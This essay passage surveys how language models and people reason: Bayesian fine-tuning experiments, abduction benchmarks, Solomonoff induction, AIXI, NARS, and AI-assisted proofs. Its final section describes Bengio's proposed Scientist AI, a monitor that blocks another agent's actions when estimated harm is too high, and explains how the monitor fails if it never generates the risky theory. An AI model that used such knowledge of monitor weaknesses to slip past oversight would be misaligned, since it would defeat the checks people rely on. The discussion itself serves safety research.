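Linlu Qiu and colleagues tried to teach models to update without written reasoning. In their task, an assistant recommends one of three flights in each of five rounds, then learns which one the user prefers. The assistant has to infer the user's fixed preferences about departure time, duration, stops and price. The researchers trained one copy of a small model, Gemma 2, on the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian, including the wrong ones, and another copy on the flights that users preferred.

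Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, examined both copies. The one trained on the Bayesian's guesses agreed with the ideal Bayesian in 84 per cent of cases, compared with 69 per cent for the one trained on the users' choices. Random guessing would give 33 per cent, and the original model did little better. This comparison favours the first copy, since it was tested on agreement with its own teacher. But the Bayesian's guesses could plausibly teach more than correct answers, because in early rounds nobody can know what the user wants. The Bayesian's guess reflects the evidence so far, while the user's choice depends on facts the model has not seen.

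Tsvilodub and colleagues then looked for credences inside the networks. Using simple formulas, they could recover approximate priors and posteriors from activity in the middle layers of both copies, more accurately in the one trained on guesses. Researchers had already decoded a prior from the brains of mice, but it was hard to tell whether the animals used it. This is easier to test in a network. Tsvilodub and colleagues altered the activity to resemble that of a model with, for instance, a very high credence that the user wanted cheap flights. They then checked whether the recommendation changed when it should and otherwise stayed the same.

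| Test | Trained on the Bayesian's guesses | Trained on users' choices |
|---|---|---|
| Model agrees with the ideal Bayesian | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Flights calculated from the model's decoded credences agree with the ideal Bayesian | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Model responds correctly to an altered credence | 0.77 | 0.52 |

Only the first copy clearly used its credences, since 0.52 is close to chance. The first copy also used them about as well as possible, because calculating the best flight from the same credences improved agreement by only 0.02. The second copy did not fully use the useful information it had about the user.

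A Bayesian can update after every round or combine all the evidence at the end, and the posterior is the same. Agreement fell to 0.56 when the researchers restricted the first copy's connections so that it could only update round by round, and to 0.68 when they forced it to combine everything at once. The first copy therefore seems to work more like a model that combines the evidence at the end, though it doesn't quite follow either method. Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that it is "not a genuine Bayesian decision maker", though it satisfies the process claim better than a model that only gives the right answers.

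### Scores for deduction, induction and abduction

Models usually score higher on deduction than on abduction or induction. Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026), in *Wiring the 'Why'*, pooled results from three 2025 studies and found a median accuracy of 80 per cent for deduction, 42.5 per cent for abduction and 29 per cent for induction. These figures combine different models and sets of questions, so they may partly reflect how hard each set was. However, *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models* (2026) tested both deduction and abduction with syllogisms, and models were still generally worse at abduction.

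People may differ from language models in which kinds of inference they find hard. In *MME-Reasoning* (2025), a test with pictures, a human expert scored 86 per cent on deduction, 77 on induction and 86 on abduction. Most models of the time were clearly weak at abduction, although a few of the best were not.

The low score for induction seems to contradict Zahavy's argument, summarised in *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026), that language models have mastered induction, are rapidly mastering deduction, and have no mechanism for abduction. But by induction Zahavy means extracting statistical patterns from huge amounts of data, while the tests usually require finding a rule that fits a few examples. A model can be excellent at extracting such patterns and still do poorly on the tests. By abduction Zahavy means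 inventing the axioms from which deductions start, which is much harder than explaining why a lawn is wet. Language models can often give everyday explanations of that kind, and the new mathematical proofs that AI systems found in 2026 make it hard to defend any general claim that they cannot form useful hypotheses.

*Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (Sun and Saparov, 2025) tested induction and abduction with invented categories, so that models could not rely on prior knowledge of real ones. A model told that Amy, Polly and Sally are cute wumpuses might infer by induction that every wumpus is cute. A model told that wumpuses are cute, strong and slow, and that Amy is all three, might infer by abduction that she is a wumpus. Models were right more than 80 per cent of the time when one fact was missing and the set of categories was simple. Most models fell below 50 per cent when several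 facts were missing and the categories had one more level.

Stronger models such as GPT-5.4 did much better, but they still often gave needlessly complicated hypotheses that explained everything. With ordinary animals, this would be like proposing that rats are mammals and that squirrels are mammals when "all rodents are mammals" would explain both. Lombrozo's students made the opposite mistake when they diagnosed aliens, because they preferred a single cause even when two were more probable.

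*AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 27 sets of problems, separating two parts of abduction, producing explanations and choosing between them. On one set about everyday events, models chose the right explanation 84.5 per cent of the time but produced an acceptable one only 38 per cent of the time. On another, the figures were 83 and 47.5 per cent. These gaps exaggerate the difference in ability, because the original versions of both tests offer two options, so guessing would score 50 per cent. Another language model also judged the explanations produced against a single reference answer, and may have rejected good alternatives. Still, the result agrees with the earlier finding that the quality of the proposed rules limited how well language-model systems found number rules.

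Writing out the steps raised one small model's score from 13 to 68 per cent on a set of these problems that required chaining premises together. But it lowered scores on some tasks that called for an open-ended hypothesis. On one of them, GPT-5.6 Luna's score fell from 77 to 65 per cent. Step-by-step reasoning seems to help most with the deductive part of finding an explanation.

AbductionBench also includes cases in which models must identify who was behind a cyberattack as evidence arrives over four to six turns. In 78.5 per cent of 400 attempts, the model named the same culprit on every turn. Only seven attempts went from a wrong first answer to a right final one. The researchers conclude that models do not update on the later evidence, but the test recorded only the top suspect, so it would have missed a model becoming much less confident in the same answer. The researchers had also switched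 written reasoning off or set it to a minimum, and models did badly in ProteinWorld with the same settings.

### People and models on the same task

Guiomar and colleagues compared people and models on the game of finding the one biased button among four. They tested models in 36 conditions, some with extended reasoning. To separate gathering evidence from using it, they calculated how often a perfect Bayesian would have identified the biased button from each player's presses and their results. Any gap between that rate and the best possible score was due to the player pressing uninformative buttons. The rest of the player's losses came from drawing the wrong conclusion.

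People lost 1.5 percentage points by gathering poor evidence and 5.8 by misusing it. Models with extended reasoning lost an average of 5.1 points by gathering poor evidence and 2.9 by misusing it. Across the eight models that played both with and without extended reasoning, it reduced losses from misusing evidence by 10.9 points but losses from gathering poor evidence by only 3.0. Several of these models used evidence at least as well as people, but every model was worse than people at gathering it.

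The best strategy is to always press the available button that currently seems most likely to be the biased one, and people did this more consistently than the models. Extended reasoning did not close the gap. One small open model, gpt-oss-20b, wrote more when choosing a button than when giving its final answer, but extended reasoning improved its button choices less than its final answers.

Extended reasoning also changed how this model handled conflicting evidence. In one game, the early results favoured button C, but results from about the eleventh round onward favoured A. With extended reasoning, the model's internal activity shifted from a pattern associated with C to one associated with A and settled there by the fourteenth round, whereas with little reasoning it stayed near C throughout. This comparison covers a single game, and the researchers did not alter the activity to test whether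 it affected the model's choice.

These studies show that a general learner can learn to match deduction and Bayesian updating on some tasks, and do some induction and abduction, without anyone building in a separate mechanism for each. So people's ability to do all four doesn't prove that evolution gave them four mechanisms. The studies also don't prove that people learned these methods as language models do, because models learn from far more text than anyone could read, and the best of them score about the same as people in the button game but have different strengths and weaknesses. Even training a model on human choices may not reproduce the way people reason. Guiomar and colleagues also tested Centaur, a set of models that other researchers had trained on people's behaviour in psychology experiments. These models performed close to chance, lost early evidence and made little use of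 what they retained.

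## Which reasoning methods should underlie artificial general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do intellectual work across all or nearly all fields at least as well as people. An AGI should reason the way people do, whether that is by deduction, induction and abduction or by Bayesian updating, only if there is some reason to copy people or their method is the best one for any reasoner.

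In a 2026 podcast interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, Griffiths gave reasons to build AI systems that start with expectations more like a child's. A child learns a language from about five years of speech, while developers train language models on the equivalent of 5,000 to 50,000 years of it. A system with more childlike expectations might need much less data, and people would find its behaviour easier to understand. But it would also be less likely to find solutions unlike human ones, which Griffiths called "a plus and a minus". In 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero, which had learned the board game Go only by playing against itself, won all 100 games against an earlier version that had started from human games.

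Copying people's shortcuts makes less sense, because those shortcuts suit human limits. On the sampling account, people who judge the chance of rain from three remembered mornings give answers that are too moderate on average. A computer can go through 10,000 records in an instant and will usually get within a percentage point of the right answer, so limiting it to three records would reproduce the human error for no benefit.

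The other premise, that a method is best for any reasoner, has better support. A valid proof is valid whoever finds it, and the Dutch book arguments and Cox's theorem apply to machines as much as to people. However, these arguments concern which answers are coherent, and computers, like people, have no fast general way to calculate coherent answers. The arguments are reasons to judge a machine's answers by logic and probability, but not necessarily to program it with either. A system could also learn a method in training, as language models have learned some Bayesian updating.

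### An ideal that no computer can run

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a kind of Bayesian updating meant to learn any pattern that a computer could produce. The observations are a string of 0s and 1s, and the hypotheses are all the computer programs that might be printing it. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) gives the formula for the probability of a string x:

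M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p in bits), over every program p whose output begins with x

The probability that the next digit is 1 is then M(x followed by 1) divided by M(x).

Suppose the string so far is 010101, and only two programs fit. "Repeat 01 forever" takes 10 bits, and "print 010101, then print 1 forever" takes 15. The shorter program gets 2⁵, or 32, times as much weight, so the next digit is 0 with probability 32/33, about 0.97. This also suggests an answer to Goodman's puzzle about emeralds, because "grue" takes longer to define than "green" in any ordinary programming language.

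On a sequence of any length, the total loss of a mixture of this kind exceeds that of any method it includes by at most a fixed amount. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, defines the loss of a prediction as the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. For a method with a prior weight of 1/1,024, the fixed amount is 10 bits.

Marcus Hutter extended the idea from prediction to action in 2000 with a theoretical agent called AIXI. It considers every program that could be generating its observations and rewards, weights them as Solomonoff did, and takes the first action of the plan with the highest expected total reward. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which Hutter co-wrote, explains that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent gets a higher average reward over all computable environments when simpler ones count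 for more. Other agents can still get more reward in particular environments.

The best-known objection is that no computer can run either of them. The philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument in 1963 that shows why.

1. Suppose that some program can learn every pattern a computer can produce, so that its predictions eventually become correct and nearly certain.
2. Run the program on the digits so far, and find a next digit to which it gives a probability of 0.5 or less.
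3. Add that digit to the sequence, and repeat.
4. A computer can produce this sequence, since it only has to run the program. Yet the program never learns it, because it never gives the next digit more than an even chance.

No program can learn every computable pattern. Genewein and colleagues note that some algorithms approximate AIXI and improve with more computing power, but the simplest of them need rapidly growing resources for modest gains.

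Another objection, which unlimited computing power would not remove, is that the length of a program depends on the programming language. In a language with a built-in word for "grue", the grue hypothesis is the shorter one. Translating between languages adds only a fixed length, so for prediction the choice of language matters less as evidence accumulates. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) shows that this does not hold for AIXI, because its actions determine what evidence it gets. Suppose its language gives it a credence of 0.99 that leaving a room ends all reward for ever. Staying gives a reward of 0.5 a day, and leaving would in fact give 1. AIXI expects only 0.01 a day from leaving, so it stays and never gets the evidence that could correct its belief.

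Genewein and colleagues suggest that training a large network to predict internet text is a limited approximation to Solomonoff's method, which might partly explain why such training works, but they call such arguments neither complete nor conclusive. Sterkenburg replies with a more serious objection, that with a suitable choice of language, any method a computer can run counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's. A designer advised to approximate the ideal therefore still doesn't know which approximation to build, and every approximation loses the guarantee that made the ideal attractive.

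### Separate rules for each kind of inference

The computer scientist Pei Wang assumes that an intelligent system never has enough knowledge, time or memory. In his Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS), every belief is open to revision. Researchers are still developing NARS, as *DriftScript* (2026) shows. Wang rejects Bayesianism partly because a single probability doesn't record how much evidence it rests on. A credence of 0.5 could come from a thousand coin tosses or from complete ignorance.

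NARS therefore attaches two numbers to each statement, a frequency and a confidence. In the simplest case, which Wang sets out in *Belief Revision in Probability Theory* (2013), the system has checked n birds and found that m of them fly. The frequency of "birds fly" is m/n, and its confidence is n/(n + k), where k is a constant. If k is 1 and the system has checked nine birds, all of which fly, the frequency is 1 and the confidence is 0.9.

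Deduction, induction and abduction then have separate rules. The table shows the results when both premises have a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.9.

| Inference | Premises | Conclusion | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Robins are birds. Birds fly. | Robins fly. | 0.81 |
| Induction | Robins are birds. Robins fly. | Birds fly. | 0.45 |
| Abduction | Birds fly. Robins fly. | Robins are birds. | 0.45 |

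Deduction multiplies the two confidences. For abduction, *Interpretations of the Web of Data* (2009) gives a formula that here reduces to 0.81/(0.81 + k). When k is 1, a single abduction cannot have a confidence above 0.5, but the system can pool several that rest on separate evidence. Pooling two like the one in the table gives a confidence of 1.62/2.62, or about 0.62.

The abduction rule is weak because it ignores the alternatives. It gives "Birds fly, bats fly, so bats are birds" the same numbers as the argument about robins. Bayes' rule would also require the share of non-birds that fly. NARS can correct the mistake later, when it learns that bats have fur and birds don't.

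NARS is also closer to Bayesian updating than Wang's criticism suggests. To make decisions, it combines frequency and confidence into an expectation, confidence × (frequency − 0.5) + 0.5. If k is 2, this equals (m + 1)/(n + 2), which is Laplace's rule. *PLN and NARS Often Yield Similar strength × confidence* (2024) finds similar agreement between NARS and a system built on probability theory when the probabilities of the terms are very uncertain. A Bayesian can also record the amount of evidence by keeping a distribution over possible rates instead of a single figure. The better argument for NARS is practical, since its rules take little computation to apply and it can stop at any time with a usable answer. But no version of NARS can do nearly as wide a range of tasks as language models can.

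### Building knowledge in or learning it

In 2015 Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum built a system that learned handwritten characters from unfamiliar alphabets. Its hypotheses were probabilistic programs that draw a character stroke by stroke, with some random variation. Given a single example, the system searched for programs likely to have produced it, then used them to recognise other examples of the character. When picking the matching character out of 20, it was wrong 3.3 per cent of the time, compared with 4.5 per cent for people and 8 per cent for the best neural network tested.

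Lake, Tenenbaum and others argued in 2017 that machines need this sort of structure to learn as people do, including models of causes, physical objects and other minds. The main objection is that somebody has to supply the structure. The designers of the character system built in their knowledge of pen strokes, and the system could not have learned anything about contracts or tumours. Wong and colleagues' tug-of-war system reduced this problem by having a language model write the programs. But the knowledge in those programs then came from a general learner rather than a designer, which is closer to what critics of built-in knowledge recommend.

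The most prominent of these critics is Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, in which systems learn from reward. Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* argues that building human knowledge into AI helped at first in chess, Go, speech recognition and vision, but that general methods of search and learning overtook this approach as computers became faster. On this view, designers should build a learner that can discover whatever works, rather than build in Bayes' rule or rules of logic. Language models support this view in that they learned all four methods to some extent from data. But Sutton has criticised them for learning by imitating what people wrote rather than from the consequences of their own actions.

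Sutton's lesson is defensible if it means that designers should prefer biases that help with many problems and become more useful as computing power grows. It cannot mean building in nothing, because, as Sterkenburg stresses, every learner that a computer can run has biases that make it succeed on some patterns and fail on others. Even AlphaGo Zero started with the rules of Go and a method for searching through moves.

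Griffiths described to Carroll a way to give a network such biases without writing any rules. In an inner loop, the network learns one language from a limited amount of data. An outer loop then adjusts the network's starting connections so that it learns each of many languages better. The adjusted starting connections work much like a Bayesian prior, although nobody has specified one.

### Whether machines can come up with ideas

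Erik Larson argues in *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that general intelligence needs abduction, which every approach to AI so far has lacked. In Larson's account, older programs worked by deduction and machine learning works by induction. Larson thinks that nobody knows how to program abduction, and that no combination of deduction and induction will produce it. Deutsch reached a similar conclusion in 2012 from critical rationalism. Deutsch thinks that an AGI would have to create new explanations by conjecture and criticism, and that a machine for updating probabilities cannot do this, because explanations have to exist before anything can assign them probabilities.

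Bayes' rule doesn't supply hypotheses, but neither Larson nor Deutsch describes a mechanism that does. Deutsch acknowledges that we need a philosophical breakthrough first. Their claims about what existing methods can't do are easier to test, and AI systems have recently found mathematical ideas that people had missed for decades.

The Jacobian conjecture is about polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches or shrinks a small region. If the determinant is never zero, the map is reversible near every point, and the conjecture was that it must then be reversible everywhere. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a counterexample that maps lists of three numbers. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit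 Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed the result with a proof-checking program. They report that the announcement credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Anthropic's model Claude Fable with work that led to the map.

Terence Tao (2026) shows in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that anyone can check the counterexample quickly. The Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, yet three different inputs, (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2), all give the output (−1/4, 0, 0), so the output doesn't determine the input. For example, the third number in the output is 2x − 3x²y − x³z, which for the second input is 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0.

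Finding the map was much harder than checking it. For the determinant to be constant, roughly 1,300 other terms must cancel, and Tao thinks it highly unlikely that anyone could have found such a map by brute force. The search must have favoured promising candidates from the start, and a model could have learned to do so from the mathematics in its training data. This is strong evidence against Larson's claim that machine learning cannot produce new ideas. Larson could reply that constructing a counterexample is not abduction, since it doesn't explain an observation. But if abduction excludes finding a map like this one, it is less clear that general intelligence depends on an ability that machines lack.

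Deutsch's position holds up better. The discovery looks like conjecture followed by criticism, a person had chosen the problem, and the explanation came afterwards. Tao describes how to build the map by multiplying a linear and a quadratic polynomial. A typical cubic has three linear factors, any of which can serve as the linear part, so three inputs lead to the same product. But Tao has no fully satisfactory geometric explanation for one step that makes the construction work. A system can therefore find a correct answer without giving the kind of explanation Deutsch regards as the aim of science. This result didn't require such an explanation, but that doesn't show that AI systems can't give one.

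### Exact checking

In November 2026 Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof was found with Anthropic's Claude and consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it on four grounds. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that it proved that exact statement. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted every step.

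Some of these checkers have been formally proved never to accept an invalid proof. Confidence in the result still depends partly on induction, since people trust the computers and software more when many independent runs agree. But the proof itself is a deduction, and nobody had to estimate the probability of the Riemann hypothesis to accept that proof.

Logic guarantees that the proof's conclusion follows, but people have yet to understand the proof. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page draft guide to it, written with the help of three AI systems. The guide reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses but proves none of them outright, because it relies on the Lean code for what is missing.

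This combination of a trained model and a proof checker fits Griffiths's view that no single kind of mathematics describes thinking. In *From Descartes to Deep Learning*, Griffiths says that logic and probability describe the nature of thought and learning, while neural networks give hints about how a physical system could carry them out. In the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, logic set the standard for success, and a neural network helped find something that met it. Griffiths told Carroll that abduction mostly concerns how thought and learning are carried out.

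Logic can also be a mechanism, as it is in Lean's checker. *Frameworks of the Mind* (American Scientist, 2026), a review of Griffiths's book *The Laws of Thought*, describes an example from the 1950s, when Herbert Simon tested a theorem-proving program before any computer had run it. He gave his wife, children and students cards with the program's instructions and had them follow the steps.

Griffiths's view that all three kinds of mathematics matter rules out very little, so a designer who accepts it still has to decide what to build in. The view is more useful for predicting mistakes. Griffiths and colleagues reasoned that a network trained to predict text would tend to give common answers even when a problem has only one right answer. They found that GPT-4 counted the letters in a string more accurately when there were 30 than when there were 29, because "30" appears more often on the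 internet. Newer systems have ways to avoid this, but a designer who wants exact answers still has good reason to add an exact check.

### Where no exact check exists

A proof checker can verify a theorem, but no program can do the same for a claim that a new drug is safe or that a new policy will work. The evidence for such claims is uncertain, and several theories usually fit it. The case for Bayesian updating in AI is strongest for these problems, and it doesn't depend on whether people reason that way.

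The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio makes this case on safety grounds. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a system that would explain the world without pursuing goals of its own. One part would generate theories that explain the data, and another would use them to answer questions. Neural networks would learn to give each theory a weight close to its Bayesian posterior probability. The system could also estimate the probability that an action proposed by another AI would cause serious harm, and block the action if that probability was too high.

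An invented example shows why Bengio wants to keep several theories. Suppose one theory has a posterior of 0.9 and implies that an action has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a disaster, while another has a posterior of 0.1 and implies a 30 per cent chance. A system that used only the more probable theory would estimate the risk at 0.1 per cent. A system that averaged over both would estimate it at 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.3, or about 3 per cent. If the limit on risk is 1 per cent, the first system would allow the action and the second would block it.

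Companies might still build agents because a system without goals would be less useful. Bengio proposes using such a system as a safeguard on those agents. Knowing whether its estimates are right is a harder problem. Exact posteriors are infeasible to compute for problems of this size, and no existing checker can certify a network's approximation. Testing the network's past predictions helps with common events, but much less with disasters that have never happened.

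The safeguard also depends on which theories the system generates. If it never generates the second theory in the example, averaging gives the same 0.1 per cent as accepting the best explanation, and the action goes ahead. Scientist AI would therefore need to be good at abduction for its Bayesian updating to improve safety.
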